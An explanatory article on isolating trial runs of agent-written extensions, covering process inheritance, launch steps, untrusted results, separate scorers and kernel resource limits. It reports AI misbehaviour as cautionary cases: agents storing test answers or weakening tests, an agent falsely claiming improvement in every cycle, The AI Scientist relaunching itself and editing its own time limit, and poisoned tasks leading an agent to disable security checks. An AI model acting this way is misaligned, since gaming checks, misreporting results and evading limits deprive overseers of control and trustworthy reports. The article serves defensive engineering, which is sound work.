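# Subprocess isolation for trial runs of machine-written code: what it protects against and what it does not

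## Trial runs, candidates and processes

Subprocess isolation means running code in a separate operating-system process from the program that started it. Programmers did this long before language models existed, to keep one program's crash from bringing down another. It is now also used for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions on a computer. Some agents write new parts of their own software and give each part a trial run before keeping it, and a separate process is usually the first precaution their builders take. The amount of protection depends on what the new code can still access from inside that process.

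### Harnesses, extensions and the loop that changes them

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and keeps its state between steps. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such programs and define the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about 100 lines for its loop and its single tool. "Harness" is also the word for software that runs an agent through a benchmark. The paper distinguishes this evaluation harness, which wraps an agent, from an agent harness, which wraps a model.

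An extension is code added to a harness, and it goes by several names. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) defines a tool as a named program that the agent can call and that stays available across tasks. A skill is a written procedure, often accompanied by a script. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point; *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) gives the example of a style checker that runs after every file write. Plugins can bundle all of these or replace part of the harness. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has built a harness in which every capability is a plugin, including the sandbox, which is the restricted area where an agent's code runs.

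People let agents write their own tools mostly because a tool, once written, saves work. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) report, secondhand, a case in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote two tools for a batch of simulated office spreadsheets. On the first task its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the run took about 55% longer because the agent had to write the tools first. Savings began with the second task. Wei and colleagues note that two sets of figures in their source disagree and that nobody has repeated the runs, so the case illustrates the motive but is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

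In each round of a loop, a model looks at past failures and proposes a new extension or a changed version of an old one. This code is called a candidate until the system accepts it. A trusted program, the controller, executes the candidate on test tasks in a trial run and compares its score with the existing version's. The system keeps the better version.

Three systems from 2026 run versions of this loop. *PluginRSI* (Shi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite Python plugins one at a time and adds a rewritten plugin to a shared library if it raises the score on a small batch of tasks. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model edit the harness it runs on and accepts an edit only if the pass rate rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts from 49 lines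 of code and lets the model rewrite any of them, with a cap on new lines per round. Scores guide the rewriting, but a new version replaces the old one once it passes a few basic checks, such as completing a task run with a stand-in for the real model, regardless of its score.

In a small experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the loop rejected one of four candidate changes. A second model proposed the changes, one for each module of a 142-line harness in turn. The rejected change raised the number of steps the agent could take from 12 to 18. It improved results on the tasks the second model had studied, but worsened them on a separate validation set and exceeded the budget for text processed per task. With the three accepted changes, the agent solved 16 of 40 fresh tasks, compared with 2 before.

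For safety, the timing of a trial matters more than the gain, because a candidate runs before it is scored and rejecting it does not undo what it did to the machine. The acceptance rules in PluginRSI and Self-Harness use only task results, so a tool that parses a file correctly and also deletes a directory can score as well as one that only parses the file.

Much of this work still happens under laboratory conditions. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the system almost always evolves a single, carefully sandboxed component and checks it against a fixed benchmark. But products have begun to do this work too. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, reviews its own skills at set intervals and creates or patches them. A system is in automated authoring mode when it writes and tries candidates without a person reading each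 one first.

### An illustrative set-up

The following example and its figures are invented. A company runs a harness that writes log-parsing tools, small programs that turn servers' line-by-line records into tables. Every night the harness writes 500 candidates and tries them 8 at a time, for up to 30 seconds each. The host has 16 processor cores and 64 GiB of memory. It also holds a repository of the company's source code and a cloud key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it act on the company's account with a cloud provider.

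If every candidate used its full 30 seconds, the night's work would take a little over half an hour. An even split would give each candidate two cores and 8 GiB, and leave nothing for the controller. A log parser needs a log file to read and somewhere to write its output, but not the key or the repository, which an engineer put on that machine for convenience.

### What a process has and what a child inherits

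A process is a running program together with the records that the kernel, the central part of the operating system, keeps about it.

Each process has private memory, and the kernel normally stops other processes from writing to it. Debugging interfaces are an exception, and some systems leave them open to programs run by the same user. If a log parser corrupts its own variables and crashes, the controller's variables are unaffected.

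Each process also has a user identity, the account it runs as. When the process tries to open a file or stop another process, the kernel compares that account with the permissions on the target. On an ordinary desktop or server, the result depends little on which program the process is running, so a log parser that runs under an engineer's account can open nearly any file the engineer can.

A program also receives an environment when it starts, which is a list of named text values. These hold configuration and, very often, passwords and cloud keys. Finally, a process has open files. When it opens a file or a network connection, the kernel gives it a numbered handle. The kernel checks permission when a process opens the file, so another program that receives the handle can read through it even if it could never have opened the file by name.

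When one process starts another, the new one is its child process. On Linux and macOS, a child that loads a new program gets fresh memory, but by default it keeps the parent's user identity, a copy of the parent's environment and every open handle that the parent has not marked for closing. Some programming languages mark most handles automatically. On Windows, the child also gets fresh memory and, by default, the parent's account and a copy of its environment, but it receives handles only if the parent enables inheritance.

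Ambient authority is the set of rights a program has because of where it runs and which user it runs as, not because anyone granted them for the task. Extensions get a lot of this authority. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers the model's own tool calls, while a plugin's hooks and helper servers run outside it with the user's full permissions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same point about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server launched on the user's machine inherits the user's privileges, and the protocol does not limit what the server does with them. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a research system, by contrast, activating a skill grants no right to use files, the command line or the version-control program Git, and the skill's tools need each of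 those rights separately.

The blast radius of a piece of code is everything it could read, change or use up if it behaved as badly as possible. If the log parser in the example runs as a plain child process under the engineer's account, its blast radius includes the cloud key, the repository, most of the 64 GiB and whatever the network connection leads to. Its purpose doesn't reduce this. A ten-line parser has the same blast radius as a ten-thousand-line program if the same account starts them in the same way.

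### Why a candidate is untrusted

"Untrusted" here means that nobody has yet established what the code does, which is what the trial run is for. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computers, calls every command, process and file from the model untrusted, and keeps credentials out of the agent's reach. Code written for safety is untrusted too. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), the tools that an agent writes to block harmful actions run in isolation and pass a security review before use, because they can contain vulnerabilities of their own.

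A risk that a programmer would ignore for a single script becomes routine over many trial runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a thousand does something harmful by accident, independently of the others. With 500 candidates a night, the chance of at least one accident each night is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, and the expected number over 30 nights is 15.

Accidents of this kind are ordinary bugs that occur because models make mistakes. A log parser might loop forever on a malformed line, or clean up its temporary files with a path that points one directory too high. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation*, which covers a library for building agents, lists plain model error among the ways generated code can harm a machine. It rates the risk as low but adds that people have seen it happen.

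A second source of harm is the score. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a candidate that scores high for the wrong reason over lower-scoring candidates that do the task properly. Shah and Kathrotia collect cases from other studies in which agents found the human fix in a repository's history, programs stored the answers to the visible tests and failed every hidden one, and agents weakened the tests themselves. In the example, a candidate could recognise the sample logs and print stored tables. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the loop selects on score alone. It is not inevitable, however. Xu put the reference answers and grading tests in place only after the agent had finished, used a script to scan the records of every evaluation run, had other agents check the ones it flagged, and confirmed no cheating in the results.

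Harm can also originate in text the model read before it wrote the candidate. Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model follows them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) therefore treats files in the working repository, command output and the model's own requests as untrusted. Logs can contain planted instructions because strangers write part of them. A web server, for example, records the address each visitor requested, in the visitor's own characters, and a model that studies sample logs reads those characters too. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Agentic AI and Security*, says, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The effect can also persist after the model has finished with the planted text. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying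 agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks in later, clean tasks.

Finally, a candidate may well import other people's code, such as a published package for handling dates or compression. That package runs with all the candidate's permissions. Some package managers also run a package's own scripts during installation, so it can do damage before the first test. The package may be malicious, broken, or the wrong one because the model got the name slightly wrong. The model itself could also count as a dependency. Hugging Face lists a compromised model as a supply-chain attack, though it considers the risk extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure.

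These causes need different remedies at the source. For example, better tests catch bugs but do nothing about a poisoned log, and a fixed list of approved packages doesn't prevent score shortcuts. But the damage always passes through the rights and resources of the process the candidate runs in, so a builder can limit it there without knowing the cause. Sorting the threats by what they touch helps with this.

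Resource abuse is the use of more processor time, memory, disk space or paid calls than the trial needs. In an example from Hugging Face, a harmless image package saves thousands of pictures and takes up excessive disk space. Credential access is the reading or use of a key, password or logged-in session that nobody gave the candidate for its task. Lasting side effects are changes that remain after the trial run ends, such as a stray background process, an altered repository or the accepted extension itself, which will run again.

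## Starting a candidate in its own process and reading back its result

The harness can load a candidate extension into the harness's process, or the controller can start the candidate as a child process and read its output. Loading takes less work: in Python, the harness needs one import statement, and can then call the candidate's functions and get ordinary Python objects back. But loading also puts the candidate in the same memory as the harness, along with any keys and scores stored there.

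### Which faults stay inside the child

The table compares the two methods for eight faults. Here, a plain child process means one that runs under the controller's user account with default settings.

| Fault in the candidate | Same process as the harness | Plain child process |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The harness stops too | Contained: only the child stops |
| Hang | The harness, or one of its threads, is stuck | Contained if the controller kills the child after a time limit |
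| Memory leak | Memory use grows until the harness restarts | Partly contained: the kernel takes the memory back when the child ends |
| Memory corruption | Harness data can change without warning | Contained: the child has its own memory |
| Altered global state | The harness and later candidates run with the changed settings | Contained for settings held in memory |
| File deletion | The files are gone | Not contained |
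| Key reading | The candidate can read keys from memory, environment and files | Not contained: environment and files stay readable |
| Network call | The call goes out | Not contained |

A crash in compiled code, such as a faulty compression library, ends the whole process, because the kernel terminates processes rather than individual functions. If the candidate runs in a child process, the controller keeps running and receives an exit code. Python's *multiprocessing* documentation states that this code is negative when an operating system signal ended the child, so the controller can tell a crash from an ordinary Python error.

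A candidate that loops forever inside the harness is hard to stop, because Python can kill a process but not a single thread. If the candidate runs in a child process, someone still has to set a time limit, or it can run until the machine restarts.

A memory leak occurs when a program keeps reserving memory without releasing it. The kernel reclaims all of a child's memory when the child ends, so leaks don't add up over a night of 500 trials. But while the child is running, it competes for memory with everything else on the machine, and a fast leak can use up 64 GiB well within a 30-second trial unless a memory limit stops it.

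Memory corruption usually comes from compiled code that writes past the end of its own data. Such a write could overwrite the score table if the candidate ran inside the harness, but in a child process it affects only the child's own memory.

Altered global state is a less obvious problem. A log parser might change the current directory, the time zone or the seed for random numbers, or replace a library function with its own version. If it does this inside the harness, the change is still there when the next candidate runs, so the scores depend on the order of the trials. In a child process, the change disappears when the process exits.

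A child process does not protect against the other three faults, because it runs under the controller's account and so has the same access to files, keys and the network.

### The launch in order

A careful launch limits what the child process inherits from its parent. The steps below are in an order that suits Linux and macOS, and Python's standard subprocess module supports most of them directly.

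1. The controller creates an empty directory for this trial alone and copies in the candidate and its test input. When trials share a directory, leftover files and caches from one candidate can change the next one's result, as Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns. The directory is only a starting place, though, and the child can still open files elsewhere by their full path.

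2. The controller starts a new interpreter from a list of arguments, without a shell. A shell is the program that interprets typed command lines, and it treats characters such as semicolons as instructions. If a log file had a semicolon in its name, a shell could run the rest of the name as a second command. With an argument list, the new program receives the name as plain text.

3. The controller writes the child's environment from scratch. It begins with an empty list and adds the few values the interpreter needs, such as a search path and a language setting. The alternative, deleting known secrets from a copy of its own environment, misses the secrets nobody remembered.

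4. The child gets three open channels, for input, output and error messages, and the launch closes every other handle. Python's subprocess module does this by default unless the caller asks for something else.

5. The child starts in a session of its own, which is a group of processes separate from the controller's. If the controller kills only the child, any processes that the child has started keep running. The Python documentation warns that they "will simply become orphaned". With a separate session, the controller can stop the whole group at once. A process can leave the group by opening another session, so this step deals with ordinary strays but cannot guarantee that nothing remains.

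6. A clock in the controller enforces the time limit. A timer inside the child sits in memory that the candidate can change. In the invented log-parsing company, eight hung parsers would otherwise occupy all eight places and end the night's work, whereas with the limit each one costs a single place for 30 seconds.

7. The controller reads the child's output in small pieces and stops at a fixed size. Many convenience functions collect everything the child prints, and they collect it in the parent's memory, so a parser stuck in a printing loop can exhaust the controller from inside its own process. The controller also has to keep reading while it waits. A pipe, the channel between the two, holds only a limited amount, and a child that fills it pauses and looks as if it had hung.

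8. The controller first kills whatever remains in the session, then collects the expected result file and deletes the directory. In the opposite order, a surviving process could change the result after the controller had checked it. The controller should also refuse links when it collects files, because a link left in the directory could point to a file that only the controller may read. All of this has to run when the trial ends in an error as well.

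After these eight steps, the child still runs under the engineer's account, so it can access the repository and a key stored in a file. Preventing this requires kernel-enforced restrictions or a stronger boundary.

### Copied memory and fresh memory

The second step requires a new interpreter because of how Linux and macOS create processes. A process traditionally creates another by copying itself, which is called forking. The copy then usually loads a new program, which replaces its memory. Python's subprocess module starts programs this way. Many builders use the multiprocessing module because it can run a Python function in a child process with two lines of code. One of its modes forks without loading a new program. The child then runs with a copy of everything the parent had in memory, and the Python documentation describes it as "effectively identical to the parent process".

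Forking the controller is the wrong way to start an untrusted candidate, because the candidate gets a copy of the controller's memory. That copy includes the cloud key, the test answers and the results of earlier candidates if the controller had loaded them. Cleaning the environment after the fork doesn't help, because the key may also be elsewhere in memory. The kernel won't block the candidate from reading it, since a process may always read its own memory.

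Python offers two alternatives. With "spawn", the parent starts a fresh interpreter, and the child receives only what it needs to run its function. With "forkserver", Python starts a small helper process at the beginning and forks each child from that helper instead of from the main program, so the child contains whatever the helper had loaded, which is normally very little. Spawn is slower, but the delay hardly matters here. If a fresh interpreter took a tenth of a second to start, 500 starts would add 50 seconds to the night's work, spread over eight places.

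Since Python 3.14, forkserver has been the default on Linux and most similar systems, while macOS and Windows use spawn. No platform uses plain fork by default any more. Python's developers made the change to avoid faults in programs with several threads, and the safer memory is a side benefit. On Linux, Python 3.13 and older versions still fork unless the program sets another method.

None of the three methods changes the user account or empties the environment. Each multiprocessing child also inherits the authentication key that Python uses to check connections between cooperating processes. The multiprocessing module is meant for spreading trusted work over several processors, so launching candidates with the subprocess module, as above, is a better fit.

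### HumanEval's runner and the sandbox behind it

The HumanEval runner, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses many of these parts. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems with tests, which OpenAI published with its code-writing model Codex. To score a model, the runner executes each program the model writes in a separate process. Starting these processes is fast enough that, in the example run in OpenAI's instructions, the runner gets through 32,800 programs, 200 for each problem, in about 16 minutes.

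In a short adaptation of the design by Hugging Face, the parent uses multiprocessing to start a child, which in 2021 meant a plain fork on Linux. The child moves into a temporary directory, disables a list of functions, sets a timer and executes a string containing the candidate and its tests. It then records "passed", "timed out" or "failed" in a shared list. The parent waits one second longer than the timer and kills the child if it is still running.

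A function named `reliability_guard` disables more than 30 Python functions by replacing them with an empty value, including those that delete files, change permissions and start other programs. It also blocks a few modules. It can cap memory too, but the adaptation calls it without specifying a limit, so no cap applies. According to the comment above it, the function is meant to keep generated code from interfering with the test and is "NOT a security sandbox".

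The guard rebinds names inside one Python process without changing that process's permissions, so the kernel would still let this account delete the file by another route. The list also doesn't cover ordinary file opening or network connections. The guard is useful when a program calls the usual delete function by mistake, because the call raises an error, but it does not protect keys.

OpenAI's instructions urge users to run the runner only inside a robust security sandbox. OpenAI also commented out the line that executes the generated code, so that users would have to open the file containing the warning before they could use the runner. The line is active in Hugging Face's version of the file.

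OpenAI's researchers used much stronger isolation than a separate process for their own work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reasoned that public programs have unknown intent and that generated programs are often wrong, since their main model solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt. They wanted a sandbox in which a program could not modify or persist on the host or network, reach sensitive resources or send data out. They chose gVisor, which puts a layer between a container and the host's kernel, and added firewall rules that blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment.

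The runner's guard and timer kept one bad program from spoiling the test session, while gVisor and the firewall in the sandbox protected the machine and the network. A builder who copies only the runner won't get the sandbox's protection.

### Why restrictions inside Python failed

One possible fix for a guard whose list is too short is to lengthen the list. Victor Stinner, one of the developers of Python, spent three years on that idea with pysandbox, a project meant to let a program run untrusted Python code by controlling what the code could see and call inside the interpreter. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) recalls that he had hoped to build it into Python itself.

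According to the README of *pysandbox*, sandboxed code could not open files, import modules or print unless the user allowed it. The project also hid the links from one Python object to others, such as those to a function's surrounding variables or a type's subtypes. By default it ran the code in a child process that could not start other processes and was limited to 5 seconds, 200 MB of memory and 64 KB of data in each direction. Users could turn off the child process, but they then lost the time and memory limits and the protection against crashes.

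In November 2013 Stinner announced that he now considered the project "broken by design". He wrote that other developers had already told him so, but he had needed to experience it himself. One of them, Maciej Fijalkowski, repeated the advice to the next person who tried, in *Challenge* (Fijalkowski, 2016).

The main difficulty is that even a small set of permitted features depends on a lot of code. *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016) quotes a message in which Stinner says that a sandbox allowing only Python's text type still exposes about 20,000 lines of C, the language in which the standard interpreter is written. A memory error anywhere in those lines could let the restricted code corrupt the interpreter that enforces the restrictions. There is no second barrier, because both share the same memory.

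Python is also hard to sandbox from the inside because programs can inspect and change almost any object while they run. A contributor to the forum thread *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* traces this to a principle of "consenting adults", under which the language does not protect people from what they do. A sandbox inside Python has to close every escape route this creates, including those that new versions add, because an attacker needs only one. Closing them also breaks ordinary programs. In pysandbox, for instance, code could change a dictionary entry with square brackets but not through the equivalent method.

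Stinner's own recommendation, still at the top of the archived project, is to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, has a sandboxing feature that works this way. The untrusted code may run any Python it likes in a subprocess, but each input or output becomes a request to an outer process, which decides whether to allow it. Extra barriers limit memory and processor time. An error in the restricted code's view of Python then matters far less, because a different process decides what to allow.

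### Reading the result as untrusted data

A well-isolated child process still sends data back to the controller, and the candidate may control every byte of it. Careless handling of that data by the controller can defeat the isolation.

Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, is the clearest example. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes a pickle as a small program whose instructions Python carries out to rebuild the original object. Those instructions can import and call Python functions, so whoever writes the pickle can run code of their choice in the process that loads it. If a candidate writes the pickle and the controller loads it, that code runs in the controller, with access to the controller's keys. Security researchers have publicised this risk since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (2025).

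A builder can load pickles without calling pickle directly, because the queues and pipes of Python's multiprocessing module use it to send objects between processes. The shared list in the HumanEval runner also relies on pickle. An early attempt to fix the format let programmers mark classes as safe to load, but *PickleFuzzer* reports that people easily bypassed the marking and that Python dropped it. The most common defence for machine-learning models stored as pickles is now a scanner that searches the file for malicious instructions. A trial result seldom needs to be a Python object, so neither defence is necessary for it.

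A plain data format such as JSON is enough for the result. JSON is a common text format that can express text, numbers, true and false, an empty value, lists and named fields. A standard JSON parser builds these values without calling any functions that the sender names. The controller should still enforce the length limit before parsing, refuse deep nesting, and accept only the fields and types it expects. It should also reject the special value "not a number", which Python's parser accepts by default. Checking whether this value is lower or higher than any number always gives false, so a rule that rejects a candidate only if its score is lower than the old one would let it through.

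In the log-parsing example, limiting each result to 1 MiB would hold the raw output of eight simultaneous trials to at most 8 MiB in the controller's memory and a full night's stored results to at most 500 MiB. Without a limit, a single candidate could exceed both totals.

Valid JSON can still carry harmful text. For example, a parser that fails may include a log line in its error message. If the harness shows that message to the model that writes the next candidate, the model will read any instruction planted in that line. The controller also needs to check file names in a result before it opens or creates anything with them.

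The exit code is also weak evidence. Jarmak notes that a test program can report success after finding no tests to run, and that a report generator can finish normally and leave an empty file. The controller should check for something that only a real run produces, such as the expected number of tests. Jarmak keeps a separate category for failures of the trial environment. If the disk was full before the parser started, the parser has neither passed nor failed, and the controller should block the parser without counting the trial as a candidate failure.

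### Keeping the scorer and the answers outside

In the HumanEval runner, the child process runs the candidate and its tests in the same memory, then reports "passed" to the parent. The candidate could therefore forge that result, and a better data format would not prevent it. This matters little for a program that is merely faulty. But self-improving systems have already kept programs that stored the visible answers and agents that weakened their own tests, so a loop that selects on score is unsafe if the candidate can tamper with the scorer.

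The remedy is to have the candidate produce answers and a separate process score them. The controller gives the log parser only the sample logs, and the parser writes its tables and exits. A scorer then compares those tables with the correct ones. The scorer must treat the tables as data and never import the candidate to call its functions, since that would load it into the scorer's process and restore the original problem. If a test needs many calls, the controller can send the inputs through a pipe and collect the replies.

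A separate scorer is not enough if the answers are in a file that the candidate's account can open. The controller can add the answers after the child and all its descendants have ended, as Xu did with the reference answers in the experiment on self-rewriting harnesses, or keep them on storage that the trial environment cannot reach. A candidate can also contain ready-made tables for logs the model saw while writing it. Hiding the answers does not prevent this, so the scorer needs logs that the model has not seen in any earlier round.

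### Who may accept a change

An agent's own judgement of the candidate it wrote is no substitute for running the candidate and reading back its result. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit the sign-up pages of a web application, and a simulator counted how many artificial users then signed up. They compared three methods of deciding whether to keep an edit: the agent's own report, the opinion of a stronger model that read the files and the changes, and the simulator's count. They ran each method three times, for six cycles each time, for a total of 54 cycles.

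The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the number of sign-ups stayed level or fell. Acceptance depended on the agent's own report in only 18 of the cycles, and every edit in those cycles was accepted. In those runs, average sign-ups rose from about 33 to a peak of 95, then fell to about 77 as the system kept accepting harmful edits. The stronger model was stricter but still unreliable, since 44% of the edits it accepted reduced sign-ups and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. The runs that used the simulator's count ended at 113. They accepted an edit only if the count rose, so the design guaranteed that they would never accept one that lowered it.

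On a second task, where anyone could check success by looking at the files, the stronger model never wrongly accepted a result, while relying on the agent's own report again meant accepting everything. A judge's access to the evidence therefore seems to matter at least as much as its capability. For a log parser, a judge that sees the output and a precise specification may be able to check a table's columns. But it cannot predict from the code alone how the parser will do on next month's logs.

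The experiment was a pilot with one agent model, simulated users and three repetitions. Park and Choi wrote down their hypotheses beforehand but did not complete the step that would have frozen them, and they later widened their definition of a mistaken acceptance. Jarmak overstates the result's strength by citing it as strong evidence from a preregistered testbed. An outside measure can also be wrong. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted more sign-ups and rewarded the change, although a real company might not want the unverified accounts.

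Jarmak applies the principle by dividing responsibility. The agent is responsible for the proposed change. A sandbox controller is responsible for execution, and only it can start a run. A release controller is responsible for the accepted version and changes it only after receiving an admissible result. The agent therefore cannot promote its own work by writing a status field or omitting failed checks. One program may fill both trusted controller roles, provided the candidate can influence neither. Jarmak describes the evidence for such gates as thin, and the case for them depends mostly on how they work.

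Recent systems separate roles in different ways. In *EPOCH* (2026), a protocol for improving software over many rounds, the component that decides on a change did not propose it or carry it out. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) uses the same model for planning, building and checking, but in separate calls, and the surrounding program enforces what each role may read and change. That enforcement is important for safety because a model may not follow limits that are set only in its prompt.

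*AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system with less separation. A separate, isolated interpreter checks that a candidate loads and has the required form, and the framework stores the versions and call records. But the agent supplies the standard of comparison, and the system may activate a candidate provisionally before anyone has tested what it does. If an active candidate runs with the harness's permissions, the isolated interpreter protects the harness only during the loading check.

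The scorer also needs protection from the loop, because a harness that can edit its own parts may propose an edit to the scorer. The design in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) tests such edits on an independent set of tasks, so that a more lenient scorer isn't mistaken for a better agent. The verdict must also apply only to the exact code that ran. Jarmak gives every modified candidate a new identity and requires a new trial. A controller can enforce this by storing a fingerprint of the candidate's files with the result and checking that the files still match it before installing the extension.

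## Limiting time, memory, disk and paid calls

A child process shares the host's processors, RAM and disk with the controller and every other program. Unless someone sets a limit, the kernel lets it take whatever is free. A log parser that needs 50 GB starts the same way as one that needs 50 MB, and the difference appears only once they are running.

### The AI Scientist's runaway experiments

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that automates machine-learning research, from the first idea to the finished paper, and that edits and runs its own experiment code. The paper reports three kinds of resource problems. In one run, the system added code to the experiment file that relaunched the system, and the number of Python processes grew out of control until a person intervened. In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every update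 step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

The last of these was possible because the time limit was in a script that the system could edit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, reproduces that edit and the line that caused the relaunching. It describes the set-up as a controlled sandbox, whereas the original paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing". The original description fits the incidents better, since even a simple process limit would have stopped the relaunching. The incidents are anecdotes, so they don't show how often such faults occur.

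The researchers recommended strict sandboxing, with containers, storage limits and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers. A container alone would not have prevented the first incident, because Docker, for one, sets no process limit by default. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, lists time limits of 7,200 seconds for an experiment and 600 seconds for plotting. Such limits only help if the controller enforces them from outside the code that the model can change.

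### What the per-process limits count

On Unix systems, a small trusted launcher can cap its own resource use and then load the candidate, which inherits the caps and passes them on to any process it starts. According to the Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* page, each cap has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which is the ceiling for the soft one. An ordinary process can raise the soft value up to that ceiling, and it can lower the hard value but not raise it. The launcher therefore has to lower both, or the candidate can undo the limit.

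| Limit | What the kernel counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time (`RLIMIT_CPU`) | Seconds of computing by one process, with all its threads | Sleeping, waiting, and computing by other processes in the trial |
| Address space (`RLIMIT_AS`) | Memory addresses that one process has reserved | Memory of other processes in the trial |
| File size (`RLIMIT_FSIZE`) | The size of each file that the process writes | The number of files, and output through a pipe |
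| Open files (`RLIMIT_NOFILE`) | Handles that one process has open at the same time | Files it has already closed, and other processes' handles |
| Processes (`RLIMIT_NPROC`) | All processes and threads of one user account | Which trial they belong to, and anything that runs as the administrator |

A limit on processor time does not replace a wall-clock timeout. A parser waiting for a reply that never comes uses almost no processor time, so it could run for days under a 30-second limit. A program that computes on four threads in parallel, however, uses 30 seconds of processor time in 7.5 seconds. When a process reaches the soft limit, the kernel sends it a signal that it can catch and ignore, so only the hard limit is certain to end it.

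Limiting address space controls memory use only roughly, because many programs reserve far more memory than they use. A limit low enough to catch a leak early can also stop a program that is working correctly. The Linux manual also lists a limit on the RAM a process occupies, but that limit worked only in 2.4 kernels older than 2.4.30.

A file-size limit applies only to files, so it does not restrict what a child process prints into a pipe. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a blog post about a hobby project, describes a sandbox that uses a file-size limit to stop endless printing, even though the child prints into a pipe. The sandbox also has an outside timeout of two seconds and limits on processor time and address space.

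The process limit applies to all the processes under an account together. If candidates run under the engineer's account, the engineer's browser and editor count too, and a limit of 40 may stop a parser from starting even one helper. If the eight candidates share an account of their own with a limit of 320, one of them can use all 320. Giving each of the eight places its own account avoids both problems. It also stops a candidate from lowering the limits of other candidates or the controller, which it could do if they ran under the same account.

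Even with all five limits in place, the host can run out of memory. Suppose the log-parsing company allows 1 GiB per process and 40 processes per candidate. Eight candidates could then use 8 × 40 × 1 GiB = 320 GiB, five times what the host has, without any process exceeding its limit.

### Limits on the whole family of processes

Linux can also limit the combined resource use of a group of processes, with a feature called control groups, or cgroups. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in its parent's group (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). A candidate that starts 39 helpers therefore has one allowance for all 40 processes. The table shows the main settings, with values for one candidate in the running example.

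| Setting | What it does | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.max` | Caps the memory of all members together | 4 GiB |
| `memory.swap.max` | Caps how much of that memory the kernel may move to disk | 0 |
| `memory.oom.group` | Makes the kernel kill all members together if memory runs out | On |
| `cpu.max` | Caps processor time in each short interval | 1.75 cores |
| `pids.max` | Caps the number of processes and threads | 40 |
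| `cgroup.kill` | Kills every member at once | Used at the end of each trial |

With these settings, eight candidates can use at most 8 × 4 GiB = 32 GiB of memory, half of the host's total. They can use 14 of the 16 cores, which leaves two for the controller.

Two memory settings are easy to forget. Without a cap on swap, the disk space the kernel uses as overflow for memory, a group that reaches 4 GiB can keep using more on disk and slow the whole machine. Unless the builder turns on group killing, the kernel may kill one process and leave the others in the group running, so a partly killed trial could still write a result file. Heo calls the memory accounting "not completely water-tight" and notes that usage can briefly exceed the cap, so it's sensible to leave some of the host's memory unassigned.

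The processor setting limits only the rate of computing, so the trial also needs a time limit to cap the total. With limits of 1.75 cores and 30 seconds, a candidate can use at most 52.5 seconds of processor time.

None of the caps applies by default. The controller should read the settings back before it starts a candidate, and should not start the candidate if any setting is missing. The candidate's account must not have write access to the group's files, or the candidate could raise its own limits or move to another group.

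The kernel keeps records for each control group, including its highest memory use and how many of its processes the kernel killed because memory ran out, so the controller can record "exceeded its memory limit" instead of an unexplained crash. Control groups exist only on Linux. Windows has a comparable feature called job objects. macOS has no close equivalent, so a builder on a Mac would normally run trials in a Linux virtual machine.

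### How much memory to allow

A memory cap that is too low rejects good candidates. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory and processor time coding agents use without resource limits. They ran Claude Code 144 times on 111 software tasks, with two language models, and recorded usage every second.

The agent program used a steady amount of memory, about 185 MB. Almost all the variation came from the commands it ran, especially test suites and package installations. In the most extreme run, memory averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, about 15 times as much. The bursts lasted one or two seconds, and memory could change by nearly 3 GB within one second. Average processor use was below 14% of one core, so a machine full of agents would run out of memory long before processing power.

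These figures are a reason to prefer a kernel limit, which acts when a program requests memory, over a controller that checks memory use once a second and kills whatever looks too large. A burst can fill the machine between two checks. The figures are also a reason not to base the cap on average use, since that would kill healthy programs during their bursts.

A fixed memory cap is a reasonable choice for trial runs, although Zheng and colleagues object to such caps for agents. A cap set at peak use leaves over 90% of the memory idle most of the time, and a lower one can kill an agent in the middle of its work and destroy its conversation. They propose a separate group for each command and report a preliminary test in which the slowest responses of high-priority agents became 29% faster. Their objection matters less for trial runs because a candidate has no long conversation to lose and the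 controller can easily repeat a 30-second trial.

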